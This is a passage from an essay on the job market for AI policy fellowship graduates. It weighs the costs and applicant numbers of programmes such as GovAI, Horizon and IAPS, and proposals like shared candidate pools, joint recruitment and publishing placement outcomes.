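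GovAI spends £12,000 on each applied fellow, plus travel and lunches, and provides a desk and a supervisor. The first cohort finished on 28 August 2026, so GovAI can't report its one-year outcomes until August 2027. The track should help match people to jobs, but it won't add many jobs unless a new operations manager enables an organisation to hire more researchers. It may also do little for juniors, because GovAI expects the most promising candidates to have relevant professional experience.

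Horizon's Career Accelerator is a remote, part-time programme that helps people apply for jobs, internships and degrees in AI policy. Horizon says participants in the 2026–27 round get nine months of mentoring, training sessions and introductions to hiring managers. They can also request up to $100,000 for career costs, such as moving to Washington or taking an unpaid policy role. Horizon can't sponsor visas, so it generally expects applicants to have the right to work in the United States.

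According to Horizon's job advert *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* (2026), Horizon planned for about 150 applications and 15 places in 2025. It received almost 350 applications and admitted 28 people, or about 12 applicants per place. The second cohort had about 45 participants, and Horizon still deferred strong candidates because it lacked capacity.

Horizon had committed about $400,000 in grants by January 2026. It approved more than 15 grants in the first cohort alone, so the average was at most about $25,000, far below the maximum. It wanted to expand to 100–150 participants a year and at least $1 million in grants, or roughly $7,000 to $10,000 per participant, plus staff costs. The advert does not include the number of participants who found jobs.

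The effect on jobs depends on how participants use the support. A grant that pays someone for a previously unpaid role adds a paid position, at least until the money runs out. Training that prepares a scientist for a post nobody else could fill improves the match between candidates and jobs. But if an introduction gets a participant a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have had, it only changes who gets hired. Counting successful participants can't separate these effects. Horizon could learn more by asking employers whether they would have filled the post anyway.

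### Sharing candidates and recruiting together

Żurek suggests that programmes let applicants narrowly rejected by another programme skip to the second round, or keep a shared database of them. This could improve matching when one programme has empty places and another turns away suitable people. If the programme receiving these applicants would have filled its places anyway, sharing them only changes who gets a place.

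Shared candidate pools wouldn't save applicants much time. If 81 people who narrowly missed a place at GovAI could each skip a three-hour form elsewhere, they would save 243 hours, less than 0.5% of the middle estimate of total time spent applying. Nearly all of that time goes into applications from people who don't come close to getting a place. The main benefit would be keeping strong candidates in the field.

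*How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants* raises practical doubts about referring rejected applicants elsewhere. Programmes may not trust each other's judgment, and hiring staff may be too busy to pass people on. Applicants also adapt their answers to each programme, which makes it hard to tell where else they would fit.

The charity incubator AIM has tried something similar. In *Why doesn't AIM maintain a near-miss founder pool*, its former chief executive recalls a couple of attempts to match near misses with each other so that they could start charities, but the results weren't especially strong. The former chief executive also estimated that recruiting from a closed pool, including people from earlier rounds, would save about 90% of staff time on vetting and communication but lose about half the talent. This is only weak evidence against pools for fellowships, because founding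 an exceptional charity is much harder than doing a junior analyst's job well.

Joint recruitment, with one application for several organisations, would go further. A recruiter who explored this for effective altruist and AI organisations found that about 20 would use it, mainly for operations jobs, but that most also wanted to keep their own process. The recruiter estimated that the system would save the organisations 500 to 1,350 hours a year, but that running it would take more hours than that. The estimate excluded applicants' time, which could easily be the larger saving.

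A short test shared by all programmes might save the most time. If GovAI's 18,000 applicants took a 20-minute test first and only the top tenth filled in a three-hour form, the total time spent applying would fall from 54,000 hours to 11,400. But an easier process would attract more people, as MATS may have found when it shortened its form. A shared test could also exclude the same people from every programme. Bommasani and colleagues (2026), who studied about 4.2 million job applications screened with one company's software, warn of this danger when many employers use the same algorithms.

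Joint recruitment mostly moves the queue, though more cheaply. It would improve matching if employers found people they would otherwise have missed.

### Creating jobs or training fewer people

New organisations add jobs if they bring in new money. Żurek guesses that people start a few tens of AI safety organisations each year, and that perhaps only a few have much impact. Suppose people start 20 a year, a quarter of them work on governance, and each of those hires two beginners. That would add 10 roles a year and lower the middle estimate from 4.0 graduates per role to 3.7. Founders usually need to earn credibility with funders first, often through the same research fellowships that are hard to get into.

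Paying existing organisations to hire would add jobs faster. Horizon's placements do this for a limited time. Another job advert, Horizon's *Senior Program Associate*, reports that Horizon is placing 35 fellows in 2026, its largest cohort, and that its main limit is staff capacity. Employing the roughly 300 unplaced graduates in the middle estimate at a Horizon junior fellow's salary of $78,000 would cost about $23 million a year. That is about 15% of what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025, so money may be easier to find than supervisors. If each supervisor could manage four beginners, the field would need 75 more supervisors.

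Training fewer people would be cheaper. Halving the number of graduates would lower the middle estimate to 2.0 per role and free some supervisors to manage junior staff. Unless that leads to more hiring, smaller cohorts would add no jobs and would mostly move rejection from after training to before it. Someone rejected early loses a few hours, while someone rejected late may have worked for months, though that work is paid and may be useful elsewhere. Smaller cohorts would also make it even harder to get into training. If GovAI had halved its 2025 intake and the same number of people had applied, it would have had about 444 applicants per place.

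The best-known programmes are growing. IAPS took 29 fellows in 2025 and plans for up to 45 in a single cohort in 2027. More than half of its last cohort extended their fellowships, which delays their job search. One fellow listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* had just completed a fellowship at GovAI after working at the Foreign Office. If that person was looking for a job, the second fellowship postponed their search.

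### Telling applicants their chances

Publishing graduates' outcomes would be one of the easiest remedies. GovAI already has an alumni database, so it would mainly need to ask alumni whether they had wanted a governance role. The most useful figures would separate beginners from experienced people and show where each group could legally work, since a British student with no experience learns little from a success rate that includes American officials.

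This wouldn't add jobs, but it could improve matching by helping people choose a programme or a different career. It might also lead fewer people to apply. If a third of GovAI's applicants in 2025 had decided not to apply, they would have saved a combined 18,000 hours on the middle assumption.

Programmes currently tend to encourage people who are unsure to apply. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* calls for revisiting the advice to apply even without meeting the criteria, and leans towards telling doubtful candidates not to apply. Horizon defends its encouragement by citing research that people from underrepresented groups may underestimate their qualifications. Both concerns are reasonable, and a low overall success rate could put off the people Horizon has in mind. Programmes could reduce this risk by describing the experience of people who reached each stage, so that applicants could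 compare themselves with those who came close.

Publishing outcomes could also change whom programmes admit. A programme that wanted a high placement rate could choose people who already had good contacts and would have found jobs without it. Its figures would improve even if it helped nobody. This would be harder to hide if programmes also reported what happened to applicants they narrowly rejected, because those applicants would find jobs almost as often as the graduates.
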